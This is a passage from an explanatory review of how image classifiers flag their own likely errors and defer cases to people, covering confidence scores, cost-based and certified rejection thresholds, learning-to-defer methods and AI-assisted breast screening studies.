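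Results on medical images were similar. Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on six image collections, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. They used the same network wherever they could, so that a more accurate classifier would not be mistaken for a better confidence score. All the scores did better than guessing, with an AUROC above 0.75, but none consistently beat the softmax score. Even at a threshold that flagged 20% of correct answers, the scores missed a large share of the errors in most collections.

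Trust scores did well on some of the medical collections but much worse on kidney cells and on chest X-rays with signs of pneumonia. In both of these collections, the network's features separated the classes less clearly. SafetyCage failed on the weak photograph classifier for a similar reason.

A wider comparison, *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024), came to a similar conclusion. It tested 18 methods on 44 image and tabular data sets and found no clear winner, and most of the differences between methods were not statistically significant. Simple distances have not done better since then. Gogulapati (2026) found that adding such a distance to two confidence measures lowered the AUROC from 0.9235 to 0.8814.

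### CANARY

In October 2026, Shin and Kim published CANARY, a method that improves on MSP more consistently than earlier feature-based methods. They first examined why those methods had added so little, then built a score from what was left.

#### What MSP leaves out

MSP depends on all 768 of ViT-B/16's features. If the features change slightly, the effect on MSP is approximately:

change in MSP ≈ g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + g₇₆₈d₇₆₈

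Each d is the change in one feature, and each g is the sensitivity of MSP to that feature. If the terms cancel, MSP stays the same to first order, which means that any remaining effect is negligible for small changes. For example, with two features and sensitivities of 1 and 2, the terms cancel when the first feature rises by 2 and the second falls by 1. Two features allow one such direction of change, and 768 features allow 767 independent ones, so Shin and Kim describe MSP as blind to 767 of the 768 directions.

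This is a weaker criticism of MSP than it seems, because the same calculation applies to any single-number score that changes smoothly with the features. Even a perfect error detector would be insensitive to 767 directions. The argument shows that the features could hold further information, but not that this information is related to errors. Shin and Kim acknowledge that the direction that affects MSP also differs from image to image, and that only experiments can show whether the other directions help.

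Their experiments compared many ways of measuring distance between features, first alone and then combined with MSP. When distance was the only score, comparing an image with its predicted class instead of with all training images raised the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. Combined with MSP, the same change added only about 0.2 points. The distance mostly measured how clearly an image belongs to its class, which MSP already measures. That would explain why so many feature-based methods looked promising but added little.

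#### How the score works

CANARY is meant to remove the information that MSP already contains. It takes the features of all correctly classified training images and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the 512 directions in which they vary most. Most of what separates the classes lies in these directions. CANARY then subtracts the features' components along these directions, leaving a residual. For ViT-B/16, the residual has 256 numbers.

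The program stores the residuals of the correctly classified training images by class. After the network classifies a new image, the program measures the distance from its residual to the 100th-nearest stored residual of the predicted class. Using the 100th neighbour makes the measure less dependent on a few odd training images. A large distance means the image is unusual for the predicted class.

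A distance and a probability are on different scales, so CANARY converts both into ranks. It compares the image with a separate set of images that the network classified correctly. The typicality score, t, is the share of those images with a larger distance than the new one. The confidence rank, c, is calculated from MSP in the same way, so a low c means that few correct answers had such a low MSP. CANARY then combines the two:

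S = w ln(c) + (1 − w) ln(t)

The weight w determines how much MSP counts. An engineer chooses the value that ranks errors best on ordinary labelled images and keeps it fixed. The weight is 0.95 for ViT-B/16 and 0.70 for another network, EfficientNet-B4.

Suppose an image has a fairly ordinary confidence rank of 0.60, but only 2% of correctly classified images have a more unusual residual. With a weight of 0.95 on confidence, the image gets the same combined score as one with both ranks at 0.51, so the residual has little effect. With a weight of 0.70, it gets the same score as one with both ranks at 0.22, and the system is much more likely to flag it.

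The residual may matter less than the theory implies. Shin and Kim varied the number of directions that the program removes, and the AUROC of the combined score hardly changed. For Swin-B, one of the networks that gained most from CANARY, it changed by less than 0.001 even when the program removed no directions. Shin and Kim attribute this to MSP already covering whatever class information stays in. If so, an engineer could skip the PCA step and get almost the same result from the distance to neighbours in the predicted class.

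#### Small but consistent gains

Shin and Kim tested CANARY on five networks under the same 77 types of condition. In 75 of them, everyday photographs had one of 15 kinds of damage at one of five levels of severity. The other two used a set of unusually difficult photographs and a set of drawings, paintings and similar pictures. CANARY matched or beat MSP on excess AURC in 382 of the 385 conditions. It did so on AUROC in 379, and its worst loss on that measure was 0.0002.

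The average gains were small, as the table shows.

| Network | Weight on MSP | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, CANARY | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.0008 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.0012 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.0045 |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.0079 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.0088 |

Among 10,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, CANARY would put eight more pairs in the right order than MSP for ViT-B/16, and 88 more for EfficientNet-B4. The study also averages the generalized risk, the share of images both wrong and accepted, over all thresholds. This average fell from 98.2 per 1,000 images with MSP to 98.0 with CANARY for ViT-B/16, and from 155.3 to 153.3 for EfficientNet-B4.

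The 382 wins show that CANARY is consistent, but they don't show that it catches many more errors. They are also weaker evidence than wins in 382 independent tests would be, because most of the conditions reuse the same photographs with different damage. A method with a tiny advantage on those photographs will win most of these comparisons.

Some individual gains were larger, such as EfficientNet-B4's rise in AUROC from 0.813 to 0.841 on the drawings and paintings. In general, CANARY helped most where MSP was weakest. Shin and Kim checked this with two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in the last stage of their training. The version with the better MSP gained 0.08 percentage points, and the one with the worse MSP gained 0.42. An engineer can therefore roughly judge whether CANARY is worth adding by measuring how well MSP detects errors on ordinary labelled images.

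The method adds little overhead, far less than an ensemble. For ViT-B/16, the stored residuals take up about 0.6 gigabytes, and the extra calculation takes about 50 microseconds per image on a consumer graphics card.

CANARY's main advantage over other feature-based methods is that it rarely does worse than MSP. A trust score matched or beat MSP in only 130 of the 385 conditions, and in its worst condition its AUROC was 0.133 lower than MSP's. A standard Mahalanobis method had an average AUROC of 0.81 for ConvNeXt-B, but testing it on that model alone would not have revealed that it did worse than guessing for ViT-B/16, where its average was 0.42.

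Other methods sometimes did better than CANARY. One of them, fDBD, estimates how far an image's features are from the point where the network would change its answer. With ViT-B/16, it reached an AUROC of 0.856 on the drawings and paintings, against 0.829 for CANARY, but its average over all 77 conditions was only 0.815. It also beat CANARY on small photographs from 100 classes. An engineer who knew exactly which images a system would receive might prefer a method like fDBD, but unexpected errors usually come from conditions that nobody planned for.

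#### Images that look typical of the wrong class

CANARY can improve on MSP only if a misclassified image is unusual for its predicted class. Shin and Kim acknowledge that it cannot catch a confident error on an image that looks typical of the wrong class. For example, a melanoma could look like a harmless pink spot. If its nearest neighbours among the benign images are close, both parts of the score support the wrong answer. SafetyCage and trust scores would also fail, because they rely on the same features.

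Shin and Kim believe that only some difficult images are like this. CANARY improved on MSP for the set of unusually difficult photographs, but for ViT-B/16 the AUROC rose only from 0.684 to 0.687, so many of those errors remained hard to find. Shin and Kim propose catching them by adding other signals, such as the distance to the point where the answer would change or a measurement taken directly from the image. They have not yet tested CANARY on medical images, where this kind of error could be the most harmful.

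### Learning from known errors

Two recent studies suggest that a detector can gain more from a model's internal features if it learns from many examples of the model's failures. One of them, *ViLU* (2025), used 13 collections of labelled photographs to test error detection in vision-language models that choose from a list of class names. A simple softmax score was again a strong baseline and beat several more complex formulas, but methods that learned from data, including the one the study proposes, did better still. However, when the models had to match photographs with captions instead of class names, one of the learned methods no longer beat the softmax score.

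*Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) examines a model that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs, so its results may not carry over to classifiers. The model's confidence was useful overall, since the model failed on 64% of the image pairs in the least confident quarter and 6% in the most confident quarter. Within each quarter, however, confidence barely helped to tell failures from successes. Even there, a probe, which is a small program trained to predict failures from the model's internal features, could tell them apart better than chance.

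Comparing the probe with confidence within a quarter puts confidence at a slight disadvantage, because the confidence scores in each quarter are similar by design. But the probe also beat confidence without that restriction in all but one of the test's image categories. This is better evidence than the CANARY results provide that internal features can reveal failures that the output doesn't, at least in this kind of model.

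These detectors may have done better than ConfidNet partly because they had more errors to learn from. The three-dimensional model failed on about a third of the image pairs, whereas a classifier gets almost all its training images right. A hospital could train a detector on labelled images that weren't used to train its classifier, as Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues recommend. But a classifier that is wrong on 2% of those images would make only about 200 errors on 10,000 of them, and even fewer would be the confident errors that MSP misses.

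## When should an image go to a person?

A confidence score ranks the images, but someone has to choose the threshold below which an image goes to a person. A hospital can set this threshold by weighing the harm from errors against the work of reviewing, or it can choose the highest error rate it will tolerate and use labelled images to find a threshold that meets it. Newer methods also estimate which images the reviewer is likely to get right.

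### The cost rule

The basic rule comes from Chow, who studied character-reading machines in the 1950s and gave a general account in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose the classifier has a probability p of being wrong about an image, and an error costs E. Accepting the answer then costs p × E on average. A review costs R, and if the reviewer has a probability q of being wrong about the same image, the review adds an expected q × E. Sending the image to a person is cheaper when

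p × E > R + q × E

or, dividing by E, when p > R/E + q.

If an error costs £1,000, a review costs £20 and the reviewer is wrong 3% of the time, the system should send every image with an error probability above 5% to a reviewer. Reviewing an image costs £50 on average, made up of £20 for the review and £30 for the reviewer's errors. Accepting the classifier's answer costs £80 on average when the error probability is 8%, and £40 when it is 4%.

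Chow's rule gives every rejected image the same fixed cost, so it has no q. Under this rule, the system in the example would accept any answer with a probability above 0.98. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version in which the cost of rejection varies between images. That would suit a hospital where a review costs more at night.

The system doesn't need to know p exactly, but it does need to place each image on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the rule accepts answers above 0.8, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. An overconfident network, however, often puts images on the wrong side. The invented network in the calibration example had an average confidence of 0.98 in its top bin but was right only 90% of the time. The rule would accept those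 answers at an apparent cost of £20 each, but their true cost is £100, twice the £50 cost of a review.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. A partial remedy, proposed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, is to give each class its own threshold. This improved results on remote-sensing images.

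#### Missed and false findings

Separate thresholds also make sense because some errors cost more than others. Suppose a missed melanoma costs £10,000, an unnecessary biopsy £200 and a review £20. The table shows the expected cost of each choice. The last column assumes a reviewer who misses 5% of melanomas and sends 10% of harmless moles for biopsy.

| Chance of melanoma | Accept "benign" | Accept "melanoma" | Perfect reviewer | Fallible reviewer |
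|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £10 | £200 | £20 | £40 |
| 1% | £100 | £198 | £20 | £45 |
| 10% | £1,000 | £180 | £20 | £88 |
| 50% | £5,000 | £100 | £20 | £280 |
| 95% | £9,500 | £10 | £20 | £496 |

With a perfect reviewer, sending the image for review has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of melanoma is between 0.2% and 90%. The system therefore needs to be 99.8% confident that a mole is not melanoma to dismiss it, but only 90% confident that it is melanoma to order a biopsy without review. With the fallible reviewer, the range for review shrinks to between 0.4% and 24%. Above 24%, ordering the biopsy at once has a lower expected loss than risking the reviewer dismissing a melanoma. DERM's cautious thresholds follow similar reasoning.

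These thresholds are only as good as the numbers chosen to represent how bad each outcome is, and few people would agree on the number for a missed melanoma. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot, where it is hard to say how bad it is to hand control back to the driver unnecessarily.

### When errors are rare

The same error flag can be worth its cost with one classifier but a waste of money with a more accurate one. In its test on handwritten digits, SafetyCage flagged 60% of the errors and 5.4% of the correct answers. The table applies those rates to 100,000 images for two classifiers, one that gets 2% of them wrong and one that gets 0.1% wrong.

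| | 2% error rate | 0.1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 2,000 | 100 |
| Errors flagged | 1,200 | 60 |
| False flags | 5,292 | 5,395 |
| Reviews per error found | 5.4 | 91 |
| Errors left unnoticed | 800 | 40 |

When the classifier's error rate falls from 2% to 0.1%, the number of errors to find falls by a factor of 20, but the number of false flags hardly changes because the classifier labels almost all the images correctly in both cases. The share of flagged images that are misclassified therefore falls from 18% to 1.1%.

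At £20 per review and £1,000 per error, reviewing the flagged images is worthwhile if more than 2% of them are misclassified, assuming the reviewer corrects every error. If the classifier's overall error rate is 2%, the hospital would spend about £130,000 on reviews and prevent errors that would have cost £1.2 million. If the overall rate is 0.1%, it would spend £109,000 to prevent £60,000 in losses. If each error cost £10,000, the reviews would be worthwhile at both rates.

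At the lower error rate, reviewers would find one error in every 5.4 reviews only if the system flagged just 0.26% of correct answers while still catching 60% of the errors. A stricter cut-off would reduce the false flags but also miss more errors. The calculation may overstate how well the flag works, since the errors that a very accurate classifier still makes could be harder to detect than those of a weaker one. It also assumes that reviewers stay attentive when 90 of every 91 flags are false.

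The 40 unnoticed errors are a much better result than 800, and nearly all of that improvement comes from the classifier.

### Certifying a threshold

An engineer who can't quantify the harm from errors can instead set a maximum error rate for the accepted answers. One method is to run the classifier on some labelled images and pick the loosest threshold at which the error rate stays below the maximum. However, the error rate on those images may be lower than the true rate by chance. If the system accepts 100 of them and all 100 answers are right, the true error rate could still be 2%, because a classifier with that rate gets 100 in a row right about 13% of the time.

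Geifman and El-Yaniv replaced the observed error rate with an upper bound on the true one. Suppose the system accepts m labelled images and gets k of them wrong. The bound is the error rate b at which so few errors would be improbable:

P(k or fewer errors among m images, if the error rate is b) = δ

Here δ is the risk of being misled that the engineer accepts, often 5%. At that level, the bound, called the Clopper-Pearson bound, is 3.0% for 100 accepted images with no errors and 4.7% with one. It needs no assumption about how the network works or whether its confidence is calibrated.

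With no errors, the formula is simple enough to use without a computer. The chance of m right answers in a row is (1 − b)ᵐ, which is close to exp(−bm) when b is small. Setting this to 5% gives bm = 3.0, so b is about 3/m. This is called the rule of three. No errors in 300 images means the true rate is probably below 1%, and no errors in 3,000 means it is probably below 0.1%. Strict targets therefore require many test images. A classifier whose true error rate is 0.1% would make about three errors in 3,000 images, so it would usually fail a test that allows none.

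#### Trying several thresholds

An engineer who tries many thresholds is likely to find one that looks safe by chance. The standard correction divides δ by the number of thresholds tried, which keeps the total chance of being misled below δ. Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search so that they try few thresholds. Their program starts in the middle of the ranking, then repeatedly moves to a looser threshold if the bound is below the target and to a stricter one if it isn't. With 5,000 labelled images, it needs 13 steps.

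They tested the method on networks of the time with δ set to 0.1%. At a target error rate of 5%, the system could accept 96% of small photographs from ten classes, 45% of those from 100 classes, and 49% of ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes. On separate test images, the error rate stayed below the bound in every case they reported. The method can achieve almost any error rate, but on a difficult task it may have to send more than half the images to a person.

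#### ShiftGuard

Gogulapati's ShiftGuard study from November 2026 shows how the number of labelled images affects the result. It uses the small network described at the beginning and compares five scores. One is MSP and another is entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over all the classes:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share. For the earlier "dog" answer, with shares of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, it is 0.27, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. The third score is the distance from the image's features to the average features of its predicted class. Of the other two scores, one combines MSP with entropy and the other combines all three signals.

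Gogulapati fixed 21 possible thresholds for each score in advance and tested them with 250, 500 and 1,000 labelled images. This made 315 combinations, so each had a δ of 0.05/315, or 0.016%. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 test images that the system could accept at a target error rate of 5%.

| Score | 250 labelled images | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 70.79 | 80.36 | 84.80 |
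| Entropy | 70.84 | 80.56 | 84.82 |
| MSP and entropy | 70.84 | 80.55 | 84.79 |
| Distance | not certified | not certified | 61.96 |
| All three | not certified | 67.67 | 80.61 |

The chosen entropy threshold accepted the classifier's answers for 846 of the 1,000 labelled images, and 15 of those answers were wrong. The observed error rate was 1.8% and the bound was 4.03%, below the target. On the test images, the same threshold accepted 8,482 answers, of which 174 (2.05%) were wrong. The other 1,518 images would go to a person, and the classifier had misclassified 534 of them.

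The gap between 2.05% and the 5% target is largely due to the correction for testing 315 combinations. If Gogulapati had tested only this one threshold, the same 15 errors would have given a bound of about 2.7%. The correction also roughly triples the sample size given by the rule of three. Certifying a 5% error rate with no errors requires 171 accepted labelled images, compared with 59 for one threshold chosen in advance.

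This explains the results with 250 images. The three scores based on confidence accepted 178 images without an error, just enough to meet the target, with a bound of 4.80%. Distance alone and the combination of all three signals had no threshold that met the target, so the system would have had to send every image to a person. A slightly worse ranking of errors therefore matters most when labels are scarce, because one confident error near the top can rule out every useful threshold.

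Increasing the number of labelled images from 250 to 1,000 saved reviewers' time by reducing the number of test images sent to a person from 2,916 to 1,518. It also raised the number of accepted errors from 46 to 174, but both results meet the target.

The study covers only one data set and a single training run, and the labelled images contained only 81 errors. The differences between MSP, entropy and their combination are too small to rank them. Gogulapati also used a simple distance measure, so a better one might have done less badly.

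#### What the bound doesn't cover

A certified error rate is an average over all accepted images, so a network with a 2% error rate overall can have a 20% error rate for one kind of image. Gogulapati's network was much better at recognising automobiles (97.1%) than cats (83.7%). The average also counts a missed tumour and a false alarm as the same error. Geifman and El-Yaniv left controlling the two separately for later work. A hospital could certify its "benign" answers separately, but to show that fewer than one in 1,000 of them is a cancer, it would need about 3,000 such answers without a single cancer, each confirmed by a biopsy or long follow-up.

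The bound also fails under distribution shift. The calculation treats the accepted images as independent draws from one population, with the same average chance of error during the test and in use. If a new scanner raises the error rate among accepted images from 2% to 8%, the 846 old images won't reflect the change, and the certified 4.03% will be wrong. The hospital might notice the change if coverage falls, but coverage will hardly move if the network remains confident about the new images. The ShiftGuard study didn't test any shifted images. The only sure remedy is to label a fresh sample from the new scanner and calculate the bound again.

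*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) proves a different guarantee for thresholds of this kind, based on how little the choice of threshold depends on any single labelled image. Its stability result is "distribution-free", so it holds whatever the population looks like, but a threshold chosen for one population may still be unsafe in another.

### Learning to defer

The cost rule includes the reviewer's chance of error, q, but certified thresholds do not. They limit errors among accepted answers but not among the images sent to a reviewer. This omission matters because reviewers are not equally accurate on every image, and one that is blurred or ambiguous to a network is often difficult for a person too.

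Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, illustrate this with melanomas that have no pigment. A network may be unsure about such a mole and pass it to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising this kind of melanoma, the patient would be better off with the network's uncertain answer. They called their alternative learning to defer. A program learns to pass on an image when the person's expected loss is lower than the network's:

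total loss = sum over all images of [(1 − s) × network's loss + s × person's loss]

Here s is 1 if the image goes to the person and 0 if it doesn't. Older methods used a constant instead of the person's loss. Madras and colleagues proved that the two approaches are equivalent if the person's loss is the same for every image, for example because the person is never wrong. They also point out that if a doctor is biased against some group of patients, the system should defer less often for that group.

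*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives the rule that minimises errors, which is to defer when the network's probability for its top class is no higher than the person's chance of being right about that image. This is the cost rule with the review cost set to zero. Without a review cost, the system will use a person's time for even the slightest expected improvement, so in practice a hospital would want to add one.

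A network can learn when to defer to a person if it has an extra output for "defer", so a network with ten classes has 11 outputs. For every training image, the loss rewards giving the true class a high share of the probability. If the person labelled that image correctly, the loss also rewards a high share for "defer". The network can therefore concentrate on the images that the person gets wrong, which helps most when there are few training images. In one test with 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew only five of the ten classes, this system was right 70.1% of the time. A system that trained the classifier separately and then compared its confidence with the expert's was right 62.3% of the time.

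Mozannar and Sontag also used real people's labels. About 50 online workers had labelled each of a set of small photographs, and the researchers simulated an average worker by drawing from those labels. The simulated worker was right 95.2% of the time, and the combined system 96.3%. The network classified 52% of the photographs itself and got 99.2% of them right. These figures imply that the worker was right on about 93% of the rest, so the photographs the network passed on were harder than average for people too. The separately trained system reached only 95.1%, but it sent the worker 21% of the photographs instead of 48%, so part of the improvement came from using more human labour.

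### CoDoC

A hospital usually can't add an output to its classifier, because the manufacturer owns the network and regulators have approved it in a fixed form. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, designed CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) to work around this. CoDoC needs only the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the ground truth for each past case.

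A program uses these records to estimate how often the AI and the clinician are right at each score. Suppose clinicians were right on about 90% of past scans with a score near 0.4, and the AI on about 75%. CoDoC would send new scans with scores near 0.4 to a clinician. The AI may be right more often than clinicians on scans with scores near 0.05, so CoDoC would accept its answer there. The hospital chooses how heavily to weigh missed disease against false alarms.

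The program averages over neighbouring scores because a small set of records contains too few cases at any one score. Without this smoothing, many thresholds can look equally good on past cases but perform differently on new ones. In the tests, smoothing made little difference with large sets of records but improved results with a small one.

#### Breast screening

The largest test used old mammograms (breast X-rays) from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom were found to have cancer within 39 months. In the United Kingdom, two people read every mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. The table compares this double reading with CoDoC when set to reduce false alarms. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom a method clears.

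| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human reads per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

Combined with double reading, CoDoC found about as many cancers as double reading alone, with a third of the work. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives, but the specificities in the table imply about 20% fewer, or some 200 women. With one reader, CoDoC also produced fewer false positives than double reading, but at this setting it would have missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. Dvijotham and colleagues nonetheless describe this combination as more accurate than double reading.

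In a separate American test, CoDoC had the same sensitivity as radiologists (96.7%) and higher specificity (90.9% versus 84.5%), and it halved the number of human reads. The test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one more missed cancer would have lowered the sensitivity by about three percentage points.

CoDoC can also adapt to a new hospital without any change to the AI. When the researchers applied the AI from the English test to an unfamiliar group of American women, its accuracy fell. CoDoC learned from local records to defer more often where the AI had become unreliable, and the combination did better than either the AI or the radiologists. This is an advantage over a threshold certified elsewhere, but it requires local cases with known outcomes.

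#### Tuberculosis

CoDoC didn't help every classifier. Dvijotham and colleagues tried it with five commercial products that use chest X-rays to decide who needs a laboratory test for tuberculosis, on records of almost 24,000 people in Bangladesh. For three products, it raised specificity by between 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points without losing sensitivity, but a human had to read the X-rays of roughly one in every three or four people. For the two most accurate products, it made no significant difference.

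To find out why, the researchers let the program choose up to ten separate ranges of scores to defer, using the test cases themselves, an advantage it would not have in practice. Even then, it could barely improve on the two best products. Those products were much more accurate than the radiologists, and their scores did not help identify the few cases in which a radiologist would have done better. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it pays for reviewers. If the check shows no benefit, it rules out only deferral based on the confidence score, since other information about the image might still identify those cases.

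#### Simulated decisions

All these results come from old records. The clinicians had read the scans as part of their normal work or for an earlier study, and the researchers calculated what would have happened if CoDoC had chosen between the clinicians' answers and the AI's. Google DeepMind (2023) therefore described the medical settings as hypothetical. The calculation can't account for how clinicians might read scans differently in a working system, where they would see only the deferred scans and know that the AI had been unsure about them.

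### Deferring with advice

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested learning to defer on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without an AI's help. Each reader judged whether each of 14 findings, such as an enlarged heart, was present. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with the AI's help 92.3%.

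Sun and colleagues tested a system that assigned each X-ray to either the AI or an unaided radiologist. It was 92.0% accurate, no better than the AI alone. When they added the option of sending the X-ray to a radiologist with the AI's advice, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and the system deferred 38% of cases.

The improvement seems to come from picking the best reader for each finding, not from recognising difficult images. A version given only the name of the finding, without the X-ray or the AI's answer, also reached 97.5%. It could only assign each finding to a reader, for example one to the AI and another to an assisted radiologist. A hospital could write that policy as a fixed list if it had reliable records of how well each reader judges each finding. The 324 images provide little data for such records, and the researchers had to pool the radiologists into one average reader because different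 people had read different X-rays. They got similar results on two larger collections, but there they had to simulate both the AI and the effect of its advice.

A second reader, whether a person or another model, can improve results even if it is worse than the classifier on average, provided it is right where the classifier is wrong. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) describes a system that classifies medical texts and passes some of them from a small language model to a large one. On one task, the large model scored 0.765 overall and the small one 0.911, where 1 is perfect, yet passing selected texts to the large model still improved the result.

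All of these methods rely on past records of both readers, which go out of date. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a survey that presents CoDoC as an example of such delegation, warns that data quality must stay high for as long as the system is in use. When a hospital hires new radiologists or updates its software, the old estimates of who is right about which images may no longer hold. CoDoC did work well with new readers in the English data, where it improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader whose work it had not learned from.

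## What happened when breast screening sorted scans by AI score?

CoDoC's results were simulated, but two large studies have tested AI sorting in working breast screening programmes. In Germany, software tagged the scans that looked most normal and warned radiologists when they had judged a very suspicious scan normal. In Sweden, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a scan.

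### Double reading and interval cancers

In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. In Germany, they read independently, and if either finds a scan suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Double reading finds more cancers than single reading but takes twice the work.

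Two radiologists reading the same scan still miss some cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data from the German programme, which detected only 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. Missed cases are found mainly as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found no cancer and before the next one is due. For example, a woman may notice a lump, and a biopsy then confirms the cancer. A programme that invites women every two years has to wait two years for a full count of interval cancers.

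Many interval cancers come from tumours that were invisible at screening or grew quickly afterwards, rather than from reading errors. Byng and colleagues, in *AI-based prevention of interval cancers in a national mammography screening program*, studied 2,396 interval cancers. Looking back at the screening scans, reviewers judged that radiologists had missed 374 (16%) and that another 468 (20%) had shown minimal signs. In a smaller review of 46 cases, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists classed 17% as missed and 41% as truly negative at screening. These radiologists knew that every woman had developed cancer, which makes faint signs easier to see.

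### Decision referral

A screening programme could let software decide the clearest cases and refer the others to a radiologist. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, call this decision referral. Their software scores each scan from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). It classifies scans that score below a lower threshold as normal and those that score above an upper threshold as suspicious. A radiologist decides on every scan in between without seeing the AI's classification.

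For their main setting, the researchers chose a lower threshold that 97% of the cancers in a separate set of scans scored above, and an upper threshold that 98% of the normal scans scored below. They simulated the system on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal scans from two screening sites that had supplied no training images. The table compares this setting with two others.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Scans correctly cleared by software |
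|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, fewest false alarms | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, most cancers found | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The software alone was worse than the average radiologist, but the two together were better than either alone. When the software was confident, it was more accurate than a radiologist, and it caught some cancers that one of the two original readers had missed. The radiologist read the scans on which the software did poorly.

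Double reading had found every cancer in this test, so the 87.2% means that one radiologist found 87.2% of the cancers that two had found between them. The data contained no interval cancers, so the simulation could not show how many cancers the software would have caught that both radiologists missed. Leibig and colleagues also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident answer, right or wrong.

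### PRAIM

The German PRAIM study tested a more cautious version of this design, in which the software made no final decisions. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed scans of 461,818 women from 12 screening sites. The software came from Vara, a Berlin company that had also funded the decision-referral simulation.

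The software tagged 56.7% of the scans "normal" in the radiologists' worklist, but radiologists still read them. It also selected the most suspicious 1.5% of scans. If a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, a warning appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could change the decision or keep it. Unlike most error flags, this warning marked a doubtful answer from the radiologist rather than the software. It appeared only after the first reading, which was meant to limit automation bias.

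The AI group consisted of 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used Vara's viewer, the program that displays the scans with the tags and warnings. The table shows what happened in this group after a warning and after a "normal" tag.

| | Warning shown | Tagged "normal" |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 2,233 | 154,891 |
| Treated as suspicious by a radiologist | 1,077 | 8,032 |
| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
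| Cancers diagnosed | 204 | 20 |

The warnings led to one cancer diagnosis for every 11 shown, a good result for a second look that usually took a minute or two. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That is certain only where the other radiologist had also judged the scan normal, since one suspicious reading is enough to send a scan to a consensus conference. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 warnings. Some of those women may also have had cancer, and only two or three years of follow-up can show how many.

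After statistical adjustment, radiologists' cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. The AI group's rate was 17.6% higher, with a margin of error from about 6% to 31%. The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 women against 38.3.

More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. Detection of these in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Some in situ cancers would become invasive without treatment, but others would never cause harm, and finding those exposes women to unnecessary treatment.

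#### Radiologists chose when to use the AI

In PRAIM, radiologists chose a viewer for each scan and could see the "normal" tag before choosing, so scans were not assigned to the two groups at random. Some radiologists read all the scans tagged "normal" in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer initially could not enlarge all four images of a scan together, and consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had marked the scans in the same program.

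As a result, the AI group received more of the easy scans. The software had tagged 59.4% of the AI group's scans "normal", compared with 53.3% of the control group's. This made the AI look less useful than it was. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group. Among scans not tagged "normal", the rates calculated from the counts were 15.7 and 12.5 per 1,000, respectively.

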